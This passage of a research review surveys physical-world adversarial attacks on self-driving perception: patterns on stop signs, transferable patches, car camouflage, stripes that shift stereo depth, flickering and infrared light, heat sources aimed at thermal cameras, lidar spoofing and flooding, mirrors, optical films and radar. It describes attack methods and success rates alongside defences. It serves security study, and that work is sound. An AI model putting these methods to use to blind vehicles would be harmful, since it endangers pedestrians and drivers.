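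Image size also seems to matter. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on the same pictures at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and found that attacks needed smaller changes per pixel as resolution rose. For one classifier of vegetable seeds, the average squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images fell tenfold. The cause remains open. Several theories predict this trend from geometry alone, but they assume that each class of images is spread widely through the space of possible images, and the real classes occupied only tiny parts of it.

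A model that rarely makes mistakes on unaltered inputs can still be easy to attack, and linear models again give the clearest account of why. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, considered only attacks that leave the true answer unchanged. A trained model's weights never match the true rule exactly, so an attacker can push the input along the part of the weights that the true rule ignores. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed and the model is wrong on 1% of them. Their formula implies that a change one tenth as long as a typical input can flip the model's answer on about 14% of inputs in 3,072 dimensions. In 150,528 dimensions, the size of a typical ImageNet picture, the figure is about 78%. The error rate on unaltered inputs is 1% in both cases, so it is a very poor guide to how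 easy the model is to attack.

### Choosing a number to push up or down

To search by computer, an attacker needs a number that measures progress, and the choice of number depends on which error the attacker wants the detector to make. A hiding attack makes a real object go undetected, and an appearing attack makes the system detect something that isn't there. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, defined an objective for each attack using YOLO v2, an open-source detector. YOLO v2 divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in all. Each box has a confidence that it contains an object and a probability for each of 80 object types.

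The hiding attack searches for a pattern that lowers the highest stop-sign score among the 1,805 boxes. Once that score is below the detector's threshold, all the others are too, and the detector no longer reports the sign. The score only has to fall just below the threshold, not close to zero. The appearing attack first raises the confidence that a box contains some object, then the probability that the object is a stop sign.

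Detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because they look for objects everywhere in the image and at every size, while a classifier gives one answer for the whole picture, usually with the object large and central. Eykholt and colleagues' first patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the image, where different cells of the detector's grid respond to it. The researchers also had to limit the search to patterns that a printer could reproduce, and the patterns had to be smooth because cameras lose fine detail at a distance.

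### Making one printed pattern work from many viewpoints

A physical-world attack acts through the scene or the sensor, without breaking into the car's software. Unlike an attack on an image file, it has to keep working as the car approaches and the pattern grows and shifts in the image, despite camera noise and possible changes in light. Early adversarial examples still worked when printed and photographed from straight ahead, but often failed when the angle changed.

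Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by building the changes into the search. They called the method expectation over transformation ("expectation" here means average). Let x be the original surface of an object and x′ the altered one. Let t be a transformation that turns a surface into the picture a camera would take under one set of conditions, and T the whole range of conditions, each with its probability. The search looks for the x′ that maximises:

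the average, over t drawn from T, of: log P(y | t(x′)) − λ × (difference between t(x′) and t(x))

P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the model assigns to y, the wrong answer the attacker wants, when given the altered surface under conditions t. The last term penalises visible changes, and λ sets how heavily. At each step, the computer samples new distances, angles and lighting conditions, finds the small change to the surface that would help the attack most across all of them, and makes that change. For a hiding attack, the detection score replaces the first term, and the search lowers that score.

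The best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle with an altered shell pattern. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, a standard ImageNet classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, another wrong object 16 times, and a turtle twice. The attack worked less often on a baseball altered to be classified as an espresso, with 59 photographs labelled as espresso and 10 labelled correctly. The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

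A pattern that works in a wider range of conditions generally has to be more visible, so an attacker who wants a subtle one has to accept that it will work from fewer positions. The simulated conditions also have to resemble the real ones. Eykholt and colleagues found that in poor light, from far away or at sharp angles, the camera no longer picked up the details of their patterns. It captured only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering, and the detector recognised the sign again.

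An attack's average success rate also doesn't show whether its failures come in consecutive frames. Suppose a pattern hides a sign in 90% of the roughly 150 frames in which a car could see it. If the other 15 frames are scattered, a tracker may never get enough detections in a row to report the sign, but if they are consecutive, it probably will. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers had a run of failures like this at the end of the approach, when one sticker began to leave the camera's view and detections became frequent again. By then, a car might be too close to stop at the line.

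### Searching with the model, without it, or with a substitute

Attackers who have the model's parameters can use its gradient, which lists how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. One backward calculation through the network produces the whole list. In a linear model, the gradient points straight to the nearest error, but in a neural network the direction changes along the way, so the attacker recalculates it after each small step. This white-box method is the most efficient, but it also requires a way to calculate how a change to the printed surface alters the camera image. Athalye and colleagues had to modify 3D graphics software to do this.

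Gradient search can fail even when there are errors close to the starting input. If a model's score barely changes when the input changes slightly, the gradient is close to zero and gives the search no useful direction. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had worked only by causing this failure. The standard search did poorly against the defended models, but the models did no better in random noise, which suggested that the errors were still there.

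Carmakers don't publish their detectors, and if an attacker extracted one from a car, the next software update might replace it. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a test of such a case, in which patches built on one driving model still worked against variants with a different architecture, although all the models used the same type of network to process the image.

An attacker who doesn't have the model's parameters can work from its outputs alone. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, lists queries and substitute models among the usual black-box methods. In a query-based search, the attacker submits slightly different inputs, compares the outputs and keeps the changes that help. This requires repeated access to the model and informative outputs. Testing every value of even a 32 by 32 color image separately would take 3,072 queries for a single step. More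 efficient methods need far fewer queries, but still many.

A car on the road is a bad target for this kind of search. It doesn't display its confidence scores, so the attacker sees only whether it brakes. A pattern that lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6 therefore looks the same as one that does nothing. At two minutes per pass, 10,000 queries would take two weeks of continuous driving. An attacker with the car's computer on a workbench could search much faster, especially if they could read its scores.

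The remaining option is to search on a substitute model and hope that the result also works on the target. An attack that works on a different model is said to transfer. The attacker needs no access to the target, only a model that makes similar mistakes. *PHANTOM* (2025), a paper on attacks against connected vehicles, describes black-box attacks as much closer to real conditions than white-box ones, and notes that researchers often build them on a replica. The result may not transfer if the search exploits quirks that only the substitute has. When Eykholt and colleagues ran their outdoor videos of an altered stop sign through a second detector, it missed the sign in 40.2% of frames, compared with 72.5% for the detector they had attacked.

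Searching against several substitutes at once reduces this problem, because a change that works against only one of them improves the total score less than a change that works against all of them. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned a patch on two open-source detectors and tested it on a third, SSD. They digitally placed patches on objects in a standard set of photographs and measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a detector finds and labels objects. SSD scored 56.9 with plain grey patches, 37.5 with an older patch tuned on a single detector, and 32.1 with the new patch.

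So the patch transferred, but it had less effect than on YOLOv5, which scored 23.6 and was one of the detectors the patch was tuned on. Zhu and colleagues show example pictures of printed patches but give no success rate for them. All three detectors are public research models. A carmaker's detector is trained on the company's own recordings, so it may have less in common with these three.

Ordinary failures may be more useful to an attacker who knows nothing about the target. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) discusses unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. For example, a model that has learned to expect sharks in the sea may miss one lying on sand. Different models often fail on the same photograph, probably because they learned the same misleading cue from their training data. Collins and colleagues generated pictures that mix in features of the wrong class,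 and these fooled unfamiliar models significantly more often than pictures from earlier methods. The stop sign on Weedman's billboard is similar, since nobody had tuned it against any detector.

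## Attacks on cameras with altered signs, printed patterns and light

Some attacks, such as putting a pattern on a sign, leave the camera image accurate but cause the learned model to misinterpret it. Others corrupt the image before it reaches any detector, in the lens, on the sensor or in the software that processes the raw measurements. Engineers can retrain a detector on examples of a known pattern, but retraining may not help if the corrupted image no longer shows a pedestrian who was in view.

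### The stop-sign dispute of 2017 and 2018

In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether a printed pattern could hide a stop sign from a moving car. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that the methods of the time could not do this. They computed patterns to fool the YOLO detector, printed the altered signs on ordinary paper and photographed them from half a metre and a metre and a half away. Because the prints were small, these distances correspond to a few metres from a real sign. At half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of those with the most effective type of pattern. At a metre and a half, the figures were 28% and 27%, so the pattern made almost no difference.

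Lu and colleagues then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely got the altered signs wrong. In one run it labelled a sign a sports ball, but only for two frames. They expected a simple majority vote over recent frames to correct such errors. But none of their methods searched for a pattern that would work from many viewpoints. They also acknowledged that their search had wasted effort on parts of YOLO's output that had little to do with recognising a stop sign.

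A group including Evtimov and Eykholt made stronger attacks by covering some signs with a poster and putting a few stickers on others. Two classifiers misclassified these signs from various angles and in video from a moving car. But the group had cropped each image to the sign and shrunk it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it.

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu's team ran YOLO and a second detector, Faster R-CNN, on the group's own pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues thought the cropping explained the difference. In a tight crop, the sign always has the same size and nearly the same position, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's own boxes are never quite accurate, so the pattern keeps shifting within them. They claimed only that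 nobody had yet shown detectors to be vulnerable, not that detectors were immune. The stickers also came from a search against two small classifiers, so they may have failed partly because they transferred poorly to other models, which the test didn't rule out.

Eykholt and colleagues responded in 2018 with patterns tuned against a detector, YOLO v2. They filmed the signs from 30 feet (about 9 metres) away until the signs left the picture, and then ran both YOLO v2 and Faster R-CNN on the recordings. The success rates are per frame:

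| Frames in which the detector missed the sign | Poster, indoors | Stickers, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, the detector attacked | 85.6% | 85.0% | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, by transfer | 85.9% | 58.9% | 40.2% | 18.9% |

Lu's team was right that the 2017 signs failed against standard detectors, and Eykholt's team showed that signs designed to fool a detector could work at short range. Neither team had tested a complete driving system. A car doing 50 km/h covers the last 9 metres in about two-thirds of a second and can't stop in that distance, so the detector would have to register the sign from farther away, at distances the recordings left out. The results also include no miss rate for an unaltered sign filmed in the same way, so the alterations may not have caused all of the misses.

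Eykholt and colleagues also reported early results for an appearing attack. They put several copies of a sticker on a cupboard and an office wall, and YOLO v2 detected stop signs there in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The camera stayed within 10 feet, and the stickers' effect depended more on their size and surroundings than the altered signs' effect did.

### Patches, road posters and camouflaged cars

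Later researchers tried to make patterns that worked on vehicles as well as signs, and against detectors they hadn't used for tuning. A comparison using AdvAD, a patch by Zhu and colleagues, suggests how much an attacker loses by not knowing the detector. SSD's precision score fell to 21.0 when the search for a patch included SSD, and to 32.1 when it didn't. Some of the drop didn't depend on a tuned pattern, since plain white patches lowered SSD's score by almost five points more than grey ones.

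In these tests, a program pasted each patch onto the centre of an object, at a fixed share of the object's size. This makes the attack much easier than on a road, where a patch may be at an angle or half in shadow.

An attacker needs access to a vehicle to hide it with a patch, but an appearing attack may need only a piece of road. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues generated car-sized posters that resemble asphalt and cause a detector to report a vehicle where the poster lies. Their method, AdvRoad, targets 3D detectors, which estimate an object's position in metres as well as where it appears in the image. The posters are flat, but these detectors use only camera images and can't measure height directly.

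Wang and colleagues digitally added posters tuned to fool detectors to recorded street scenes, 7 to 10 metres from the car, and ran 2,000 trials on each of six detectors. The detectors reported a false vehicle within 2 metres of the poster in 37% to 63% of trials, compared with less than 2% without one. An ordinary photograph of a car, laid flat on the road, fooled one detector in 45% of trials, compared with 49% for the tuned poster, but fooled another in only 6%, compared with 45% for the tuned poster. Drivers are also far more likely to notice a photograph of a car.

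The digital results overstate what an attacker could expect on a street. The team counted every detection with a confidence above 0.1, so many of the false vehicles may have been weak detections that a stricter threshold would discard. It also adapted each poster to the scene. Without this step, the success rate against one detector fell from 63% to 23%. A printed poster succeeded in 19.5% of attempts indoors, 28.3% in shade and 49.4% in sunlight, against a detector that the team had trained for its own camera. Range also limits the attack, since a car doing 50 km/h crosses the stretch between 10 and 7 metres from a poster in about a fifth of a second.

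Retraining helped more against some posters than others. An earlier type of poster, with one fixed and garish pattern, succeeded in 91% of trials against one of the detectors, but in less than 2% after the researchers added it to the training data. The asphalt-like posters still worked in about 20% of trials after the same treatment. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the posters' variety and their resemblance to real road surfaces, which make it harder for a detector to learn to ignore them.

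Camouflage instead hides a real car. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attacked models that merge images from six cameras into one overhead map of the surroundings. They covered the whole car because a patch on one side has no effect when the car is seen from the other. They searched for a texture that makes the map resemble the map of the same scene without the car. Many models build such a map, so a texture that works on one has a good chance of working on others.

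In simulation, the camouflage cut the attacked detector's average precision, a score between 0 and 1, from 0.618 to 0.191. The team then stuck a printed version onto a full-size Audi and recorded 150 samples from different distances and angles. Three detectors that were not used to design the camouflage missed 42%, 47% and 64% of the cars they had detected in normal paint, an average of 51%. With an older camouflage, designed for ordinary single-camera detectors, the same three missed 29% to 43%. These rates are per sample, not per drive. They also count a car as missed if the detector's box overlapped it too little, so the detectors may have found some of the "missed" cars but placed the box slightly off.

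The effect also varied across the 24 combinations of distance and angle that Lyu and colleagues tested in simulation. At one angle, the detector's precision was 0.001 from 40 metres away, so it practically never found the car. From 15 metres at the same angle, its precision was 0.641, about the same as with normal paint. A car driving up to the camouflaged vehicle might therefore detect it partway through the approach, perhaps too late.

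Fine-tuning the attacked detector on 500 images of the camouflage raised its precision to 0.615. Another model recovered less well, to 0.479 compared with 0.721 before the attack. Both were tested on the same camouflage they had been retrained on, so the results don't show how well they would resist a new one that an attacker could compute against the retrained model. However, each camouflage fits only one shape of car, so the attacker has to compute a new one for each type of vehicle and then wrap a whole car in it.

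### Stripes that shift stereo depth

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Its software finds the same point in both images and measures how far the point has shifted between them. If the shift is d pixels, the distance to the point is:

Z = f × B / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the lenses. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones. If f × B is 120, a point that shifts by 12 pixels is 10 metres away. On a striped surface, one stripe looks much like the next. If the software pairs a stripe with a neighbour 4 pixels away, the shift becomes 8 or 16 pixels, and the surface appears to be 15 or 7.5 metres away.

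In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker can control a stereo camera's depth error quite finely with simple repeating patterns, without optimising them against a learned model. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras divide the scene into pixels and how the two images are calibrated, both of which can affect which match the software selects. With one commercial camera, the ZED2, the largest shifts they produced made obstacles appear 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

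The team found the same weakness in two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo images with lidar. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular driving framework, and in simulation the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it appear closer than it was. This type of error caused the emergency braking. Making an obstacle appear farther away could be more dangerous, because a car might brake too late.

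Stripes also occur by accident, for example on fences. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, told the University of Florida that this makes them a safety problem even without a sophisticated attacker. For the standard algorithms, her team wrote software that recognises repeated patterns and prevents wrong matches. They also modified the neural networks themselves rather than simply adding striped scenes to the training data.

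Bright lights and flat pictures can also mislead depth estimates. *DoubleStar* (2021) used a pair of bright lights, which the software matched as if they were one object, producing a false obstacle close to the camera. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, collected almost 3,000 scenes with flat pictures that look three-dimensional to people. The pictures misled depth models that use one, two or several cameras, although nobody had tuned the pictures to fool these models.

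A stereo camera's second lens doesn't help much if the image from the first is bad. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested a stereo camera with a scratched glass cover over only one lens. Part of the scene appeared as a solid surface much closer than it really was. This attack requires access to the car's camera, whereas a striped surface only has to be in view. But the attacker needs that access only once, because the scratches stay on the camera wherever the car goes.

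### Flickering and invisible light

Many road scenes contain both glare and deep shadow, which high-dynamic-range (HDR) cameras handle by taking several exposures in quick succession and merging them. This works well if the light stays roughly constant between exposures. *Lights, Camera, Attack*, a September 2026 paper by researchers in the United States and Germany, describes how rapidly pulsing light can disrupt the merging. Laskov (2026) writes in *Hacking traffic cams, DVRs, and autonomous cars with a flashlight* that the resulting images can be dark, far too bright or distorted. He lists road cameras, video recorders, self-driving cars and an iPhone 16 among the targets.

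Laskov doesn't report how often a detector would miss something or for how long. An attacker would presumably also have to keep the light on the camera as the car moves. Still, a strong commercial torch is enough, and it degrades the image before the detector receives it. The flashing emergency lamps that Feldman's team studied also degrade the image at this stage, but through glare in the lens rather than the merging of exposures.

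Another attack exploits the rolling shutter, used in many cameras, which records an image row by row instead of all at once. If a lamp lighting a sign flickers too fast for people to notice, some rows record the sign under different light from others, and stripes appear across it in the image. In *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (2026), Guo, Wu and colleagues used LEDs to produce stripes that mislead traffic sign recognition. The attack relies on both the rolling shutter and a weakness in the learned model, so engineers could respond by changing the sensor or the training. Guo and colleagues note that the attack must produce a stable wrong result, not just an occasional one, to be a real threat.

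*Invisible Reflections* (2024) describes an attack that shines an infrared laser, which people can't see, on a traffic sign and changes how the sign appears to the camera. Ordinary cameras have a filter that blocks infrared, but some self-driving cars use cameras without one to improve detection in the dark, and the attack works only on these. Adding a filter would stop it but make the cameras perform somewhat worse at night. In work presented in 2024, Bhupathiraju, Sato and colleagues aimed a laser at a traffic light. The reflectors inside scattered the beam, so a lamp that was off appeared to be lit.

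### Heat and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, so they can detect pedestrians in darkness and fog. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies including Zoox and Nuro have added them to their vehicles. The team found three weaknesses in the cameras themselves. An attacker can exploit each one with a hot object in the camera's view, without knowing anything about the car's detector.

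The most serious weakness is in how the camera adjusts contrast. A thermal sensor distinguishes thousands of levels of heat, but the image that the detector receives has only 256 shades of grey. The camera normally finds the shades that cover most of the image, limits the share of contrast they take up, and uses the rest to bring out fainter details. In a scene with many different temperatures, no single shade may be common enough to reach that limit. The camera then simply stretches the whole range from coldest to hottest over the available shades. Leaving out a constant that depends on the camera, an object with heat reading I gets the shade:

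shade = 255 × (I − coldest) / (hottest − coldest)

Suppose the readings in a scene run from 1,000 to 5,000, with a pedestrian at 4,000 and the wall behind at 2,000. The camera gives the pedestrian shade 191 and the wall shade 64. If an object with a reading of 16,000 comes into view, the pedestrian drops to 51 and the wall to 17. The difference between them shrinks from 127 shades to 34, although neither has changed temperature. In laboratory tests, a heat source reduced a pedestrian's brightness in the image by up to 91%. The loss was the same wherever the pedestrian stood, because the camera rescales the whole image.

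This condition is common even without an attacker. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that, at one typical camera setting, 19%, 35% and 61% of the images in three public thermal datasets would make the camera fall back on simple stretching. Most of those images probably contain nothing hot enough to hide a pedestrian, but an attacker only has to add something that is.

Attackers can also exploit the way thermal cameras calibrate. Thermal sensors drift as they warm up, so the camera recalculates a correction for each pixel every few minutes. If a hot object is in view at that moment, the camera treats part of the object's heat as sensor error and keeps subtracting it after the object is gone. This leaves a false shape in the image until the next calibration, so a detector may report a pedestrian minutes after the attacker has removed the heat source.

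Reflections inside the lens can also create false objects. In the thermal cameras that the team studied, these reflections keep the shape of the heat source, whereas in an ordinary camera they usually take the shape of the aperture. A heat source shaped like a person can therefore produce a second, false person on the opposite side of the image.

The team digitally added the contrast loss to a standard set of thermal driving images. Three detectors' precision scores for pedestrians fell below 0.1, from 0.30, 0.35 and 0.73, though the first two were already poor. In real driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the detectors missed pedestrians in up to 100% of cases, and attempts to create false obstacles succeeded up to 91% of the time. Adding an ordinary camera helped little, as two models that used both cameras still lost 45% of their precision.

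The score of the newest detector, YOLOv8, declined more gradually as the heat source got hotter. Bhupathiraju and colleagues suspect this is because its training images included artificial changes in brightness and contrast. Such training can help while some contrast remains, but no detector can recover a pedestrian whose shade has merged with the background. The team therefore changed the image processing, adding software that detects these faults and suppresses their effects. This reduced the loss of precision caused by the contrast fault from 50% to 4%, without retraining the detectors to recognise heat attacks.

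## Attacks on lidar, radar and combined sensors

Many driverless cars carry lidar and radar partly to make up for the weaknesses of cameras. A sticker or poster barely affects these sensors. But an attacker can send a false reflection, redirect the real one, or change an object's shape so that a detector no longer recognises it. Whether the car then makes a mistake depends on how its software combines data from the sensors.

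### How false pulses add and erase objects

A lidar fires each laser pulse in a known direction. The light travels to the object and back, so the lidar calculates the distance d as:

d = c × Δt / 2

Here c is the speed of light and Δt is the time between firing a pulse and receiving its reflection. A reflection that arrives after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) comes from something 30 metres away. The lidar repeats this in thousands of directions, about ten times a second on many models. The results form a point cloud, in which a detector recognises the shapes of cars and people.

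This calculation doesn't depend on where the light came from. If an attacker's pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar records a point 15 metres away, even if the road there is empty. Spoofing means sending a sensor false signals that it accepts as genuine, and enough false points in the right arrangement can make a detector report a wall or a car. The simplest method is to replay the lidar's own pulses. Replay can't place an object closer than the attacker, as Sato, Suzuki and colleagues explain in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025). To place one closer, the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire in each direction.

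False pulses can also erase real objects. If a false pulse is stronger than the genuine reflection, the lidar records the false distance instead of the true one. With precise timing, an attacker can move all of an object's points far into the distance, or so close to the sensor that the software discards them. A cruder attack floods the lidar with rapid pulses, so that it records more or less random distances. The points that outlined a pedestrian then scatter, so the detector has no shape to recognise.

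*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes a flooded point cloud as nearly random noise, from which software can't recover the original scene. Sato and colleagues expect the flooding to be easy to detect, because the noise is distinctive. A car could then slow down, but its lidar would still provide no information about what was ahead.

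### What newer lidars stop

Many newer lidars use timing randomisation, firing at slightly irregular moments so that an attacker can't predict the next pulse. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves a false point by 1.5 metres. According to Sato and colleagues, this feature defeats injection and removal attacks that depend on synchronising with the lidar. It doesn't stop flooding, which works without synchronisation.

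Pulse fingerprinting checks whether the light came from the lidar itself. Manufacturers don't publish the details, but measurements suggest that some lidars fire pairs of pulses, vary the gap between them at random, and accept a reflection only if the gap matches. False pulses then get through only when two of them happen to have the right spacing. Sato and colleagues estimate the chance of this, in the ideal case, as:

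chance of acceptance = the smaller of 1 and (timing error the lidar tolerates / time between the attacker's pulses)

If the gap between the attacker's pulses is five times the timing error the lidar tolerates, about one attempt in five succeeds. Firing more often raises the chance of success but overheats the laser, weakening its pulses until they no longer overpower genuine reflections. Against two lidars that use fingerprinting, ordinary flooding removed at most about 20% of the points.

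Sato and colleagues reduced the overheating by flooding the lidar only while it scanned the object they wanted to hide. The attacker must know roughly how the lidar is timed, but not the exact moment of each pulse. In stationary indoor tests, the new attack removed 100% of the points in a 20-degree sector from one of the two lidars and 96% from the other. Outdoors, it hid a car parked 12 metres away, which a detector from Baidu's Apollo software missed about 98% of the time over 15 seconds.

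Fingerprinting works better on some models than on others. A third lidar accepted such large timing errors that ordinary flooding worked on it too. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with one another, not to keep out attackers. A more complex fingerprint would need more pulses, so the lidar would either have to use more laser power, which could endanger people's eyes, or lose range.

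An attacker may also be able to manipulate a lidar's output without laser light. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) investigated using electromagnetic interference to do this. Checks on incoming light may not help if the false signal enters through the electronics.

### A laser aimed at a car doing 60 km/h

Until 2025, researchers had shown lidar spoofing only in laboratories or at very low speed. Sato and colleagues reviewed eight earlier physical experiments and found that none had attacked a target approaching faster than 5 km/h, a target more than 15 metres away, or a vehicle controlled by driving software. Aiming is a large part of the difficulty, since a one-degree error misses by about 1.7 metres at a distance of 100 metres.

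The team built an infrared laser that tracked a car's lidar and aimed itself. It used commercially available parts, but building it took specialist knowledge of optics and electronics. The team also assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height.

On a private road, a human drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. The team placed the laser beside the road, 10 metres from the pedestrian, and began the attack when the car was about 110 metres away. They made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h. Higher speeds did not make the attack noticeably less effective.

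The table gives results at 60 km/h for a newer lidar that the team doesn't list as using fingerprinting, and for one that it does. Each percentage is a share of the measurements in that distance band, not of whole drives. The two tests used different detectors, so the lidars aren't the only difference between them.

| Distance to pedestrian | Newer lidar: missed under attack | Newer lidar: missed without attack | Fingerprinting lidar: missed under attack | Fingerprinting lidar: missed without attack |
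|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake to a stop. If the software took half a second to react, it would have to detect the pedestrian from about 28 metres away. With the first lidar, the detector missed the pedestrian in at least 96% of measurements until the car was too close to stop. The attack had to remove nearly all of the pedestrian's points, because the detector often still recognised a person when more than about 5% remained.

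The result for the fingerprinting lidar is much weaker. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the test shows no effect at the distance that matters most for braking. Sato and colleagues attribute the decline at close range mainly to their equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's pulses and did not fire. They expect better equipment to fix this but haven't shown that it would.

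Researchers injected a false wall into lidar data in front of a moving car, with more than 1,000 points when the wall was 20 to 30 metres away. The attack worked on an older lidar with a predictable scan pattern, and randomising its timing should prevent the attack.

In the high-speed tests, no software reacted to the missing pedestrian or the false wall. The team therefore ran a closed-loop test, in which the car's reactions change what it senses next. The test vehicle was a small research vehicle with an older lidar and the Autoware driving system. Without an attack, it stopped 7 metres from an inflatable dummy car. Under the flooding attack, it drove into the dummy at up to 5 km/h. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there until the attack ended.

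The size of the test road and the risk of damage kept these speeds low. Sato and colleagues think a high-speed crash is very likely feasible, because removal worked at 60 km/h and the software failed to stop at 5 km/h. That is plausible for a car that relies on a similar lidar. But the closed-loop vehicle detected obstacles by grouping nearby lidar points, without a camera that might have detected the dummy, so the test provides little evidence about cars that combine sensors.

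### Mirrors, mats and tape

A mirror can mislead a lidar without any laser, by redirecting the lidar's own pulses. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, studied flat mirrors that an attacker could place beside a road. If a pulse bounces off a mirror, hits an object and returns the same way, the lidar records a point in the direction of the mirror at this distance:

measured distance = distance from lidar to mirror + distance from mirror to object

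If a mirror 6 metres away reflects a lidar's pulses back onto the side of the car, the lidar records an object about 12 metres away, behind the mirror. If the mirror stands on a street corner, this phantom object can appear in the path of a car that is about to turn. A mirror can also hide an obstacle behind it by deflecting the pulses towards the sky or the ground.

Yahia and colleagues tested this with a real vehicle running Autoware, and phantoms made it brake unnecessarily. According to the abstract of the published version, in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), even small, cheap mirrors produced phantoms that the system classified as a vehicle with 74% confidence.

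Fingerprinting can't expose these phantoms, because the light did come from the lidar. But Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) point out in *MirrorGuard* that the phantoms have other telltale signs. The light reflects off the mirror twice, so a mirror that reflects 80% of it makes a phantom 64% as bright as the object would otherwise have been. Every phantom point also lies behind a solid surface that the lidar's pulses couldn't have passed through.

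Software based on these clues removed 96.31% of the phantom vehicle's points in nine recordings of the real attack and left 99.99% of other points untouched. The method does not cover mirrors that hide objects, or curved or moving mirrors. *MirrorDrift* (2026) studies moving-mirror attacks on software that works out a vehicle's position by matching successive lidar scans. Its tests included a lidar with pulse fingerprinting.

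Flat reflective material can also create a false shadow in the point cloud. A lidar gets no points from the area behind a solid object, and detectors can learn to treat such gaps as a sign that something is there. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues exploited this with a passive attack in *Invisible but Detected*. They also proposed a check that they say stopped the attack every time with little loss of detection accuracy.

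Other attacks change the sensor's view rather than the scene. At the VehicleSec conference in August 2026, Calipari and colleagues from the Technical University of Munich presented an attack that uses a transparent film over a lidar or camera to bend light by a fixed angle. USENIX lists their paper as the conference's best, and the abstract describes laboratory experiments and tests on a research vehicle. The film shifted the sensor's view by 20 degrees. At that angle, an object 20 metres straight ahead would appear almost 7 metres to one side, about the width of two lanes.

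The detectors' confidence scores stayed almost as high as before, since the objects looked normal and only their positions had changed. Monitoring those scores would therefore not reveal the attack. The shift mainly disrupted camera-based lane detection and lidar-based estimates of the vehicle's own movement. Either error could send a car into the opposite lane.

An attacker has to touch the car to apply the film, as Laskov (2026) notes in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, but can reach the sensors from outside. Like the scratches in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, the film affects only that car, and it stays until someone notices it or cleans the sensor. A mirror at a junction, by contrast, could affect every passing car with a vulnerable lidar.

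### Radar

Fog and darkness hardly affect radar. Many automotive radars send out a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time a reflection returns, the outgoing wave has reached a higher frequency, and the difference between the two gives the distance. A false signal with the same pattern can make an object appear at the wrong distance. If it arrives 100 nanoseconds later than a genuine reflection would, the object appears 15 metres farther away, just as with lidar. Sato and colleagues cite a 2019 demonstration of this kind of spoofing.

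An attacker can also interfere with radar passively, by changing what reflects the waves. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (abstract quoted in Robophilosophy's *Malicious Attacks Against Autonomous Vehicles*) describes a type of object that can fool radar, lidar and cameras at the same time. In experiments, two small objects of this type continuously hid a car from the perception system of a real driverless test vehicle.

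This is more serious than an attack on radar alone because the hidden object was a car, which each of the three sensors can normally detect on its own. However, the abstract gives no success rate, distance or speed, and no information on whether the test vehicle then made a dangerous manoeuvre.

### Objects shaped to escape camera and lidar

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) fooled both sensors with a single object. This was the first work on driving systems to challenge engineers' long-standing assumption that at least one sensor would keep working during an attack, so that a car could use it to correct the others. Stickers would have changed only the camera image, so the researchers changed the object's shape, which alters both the light and shade in the image and the points that a lidar measures.

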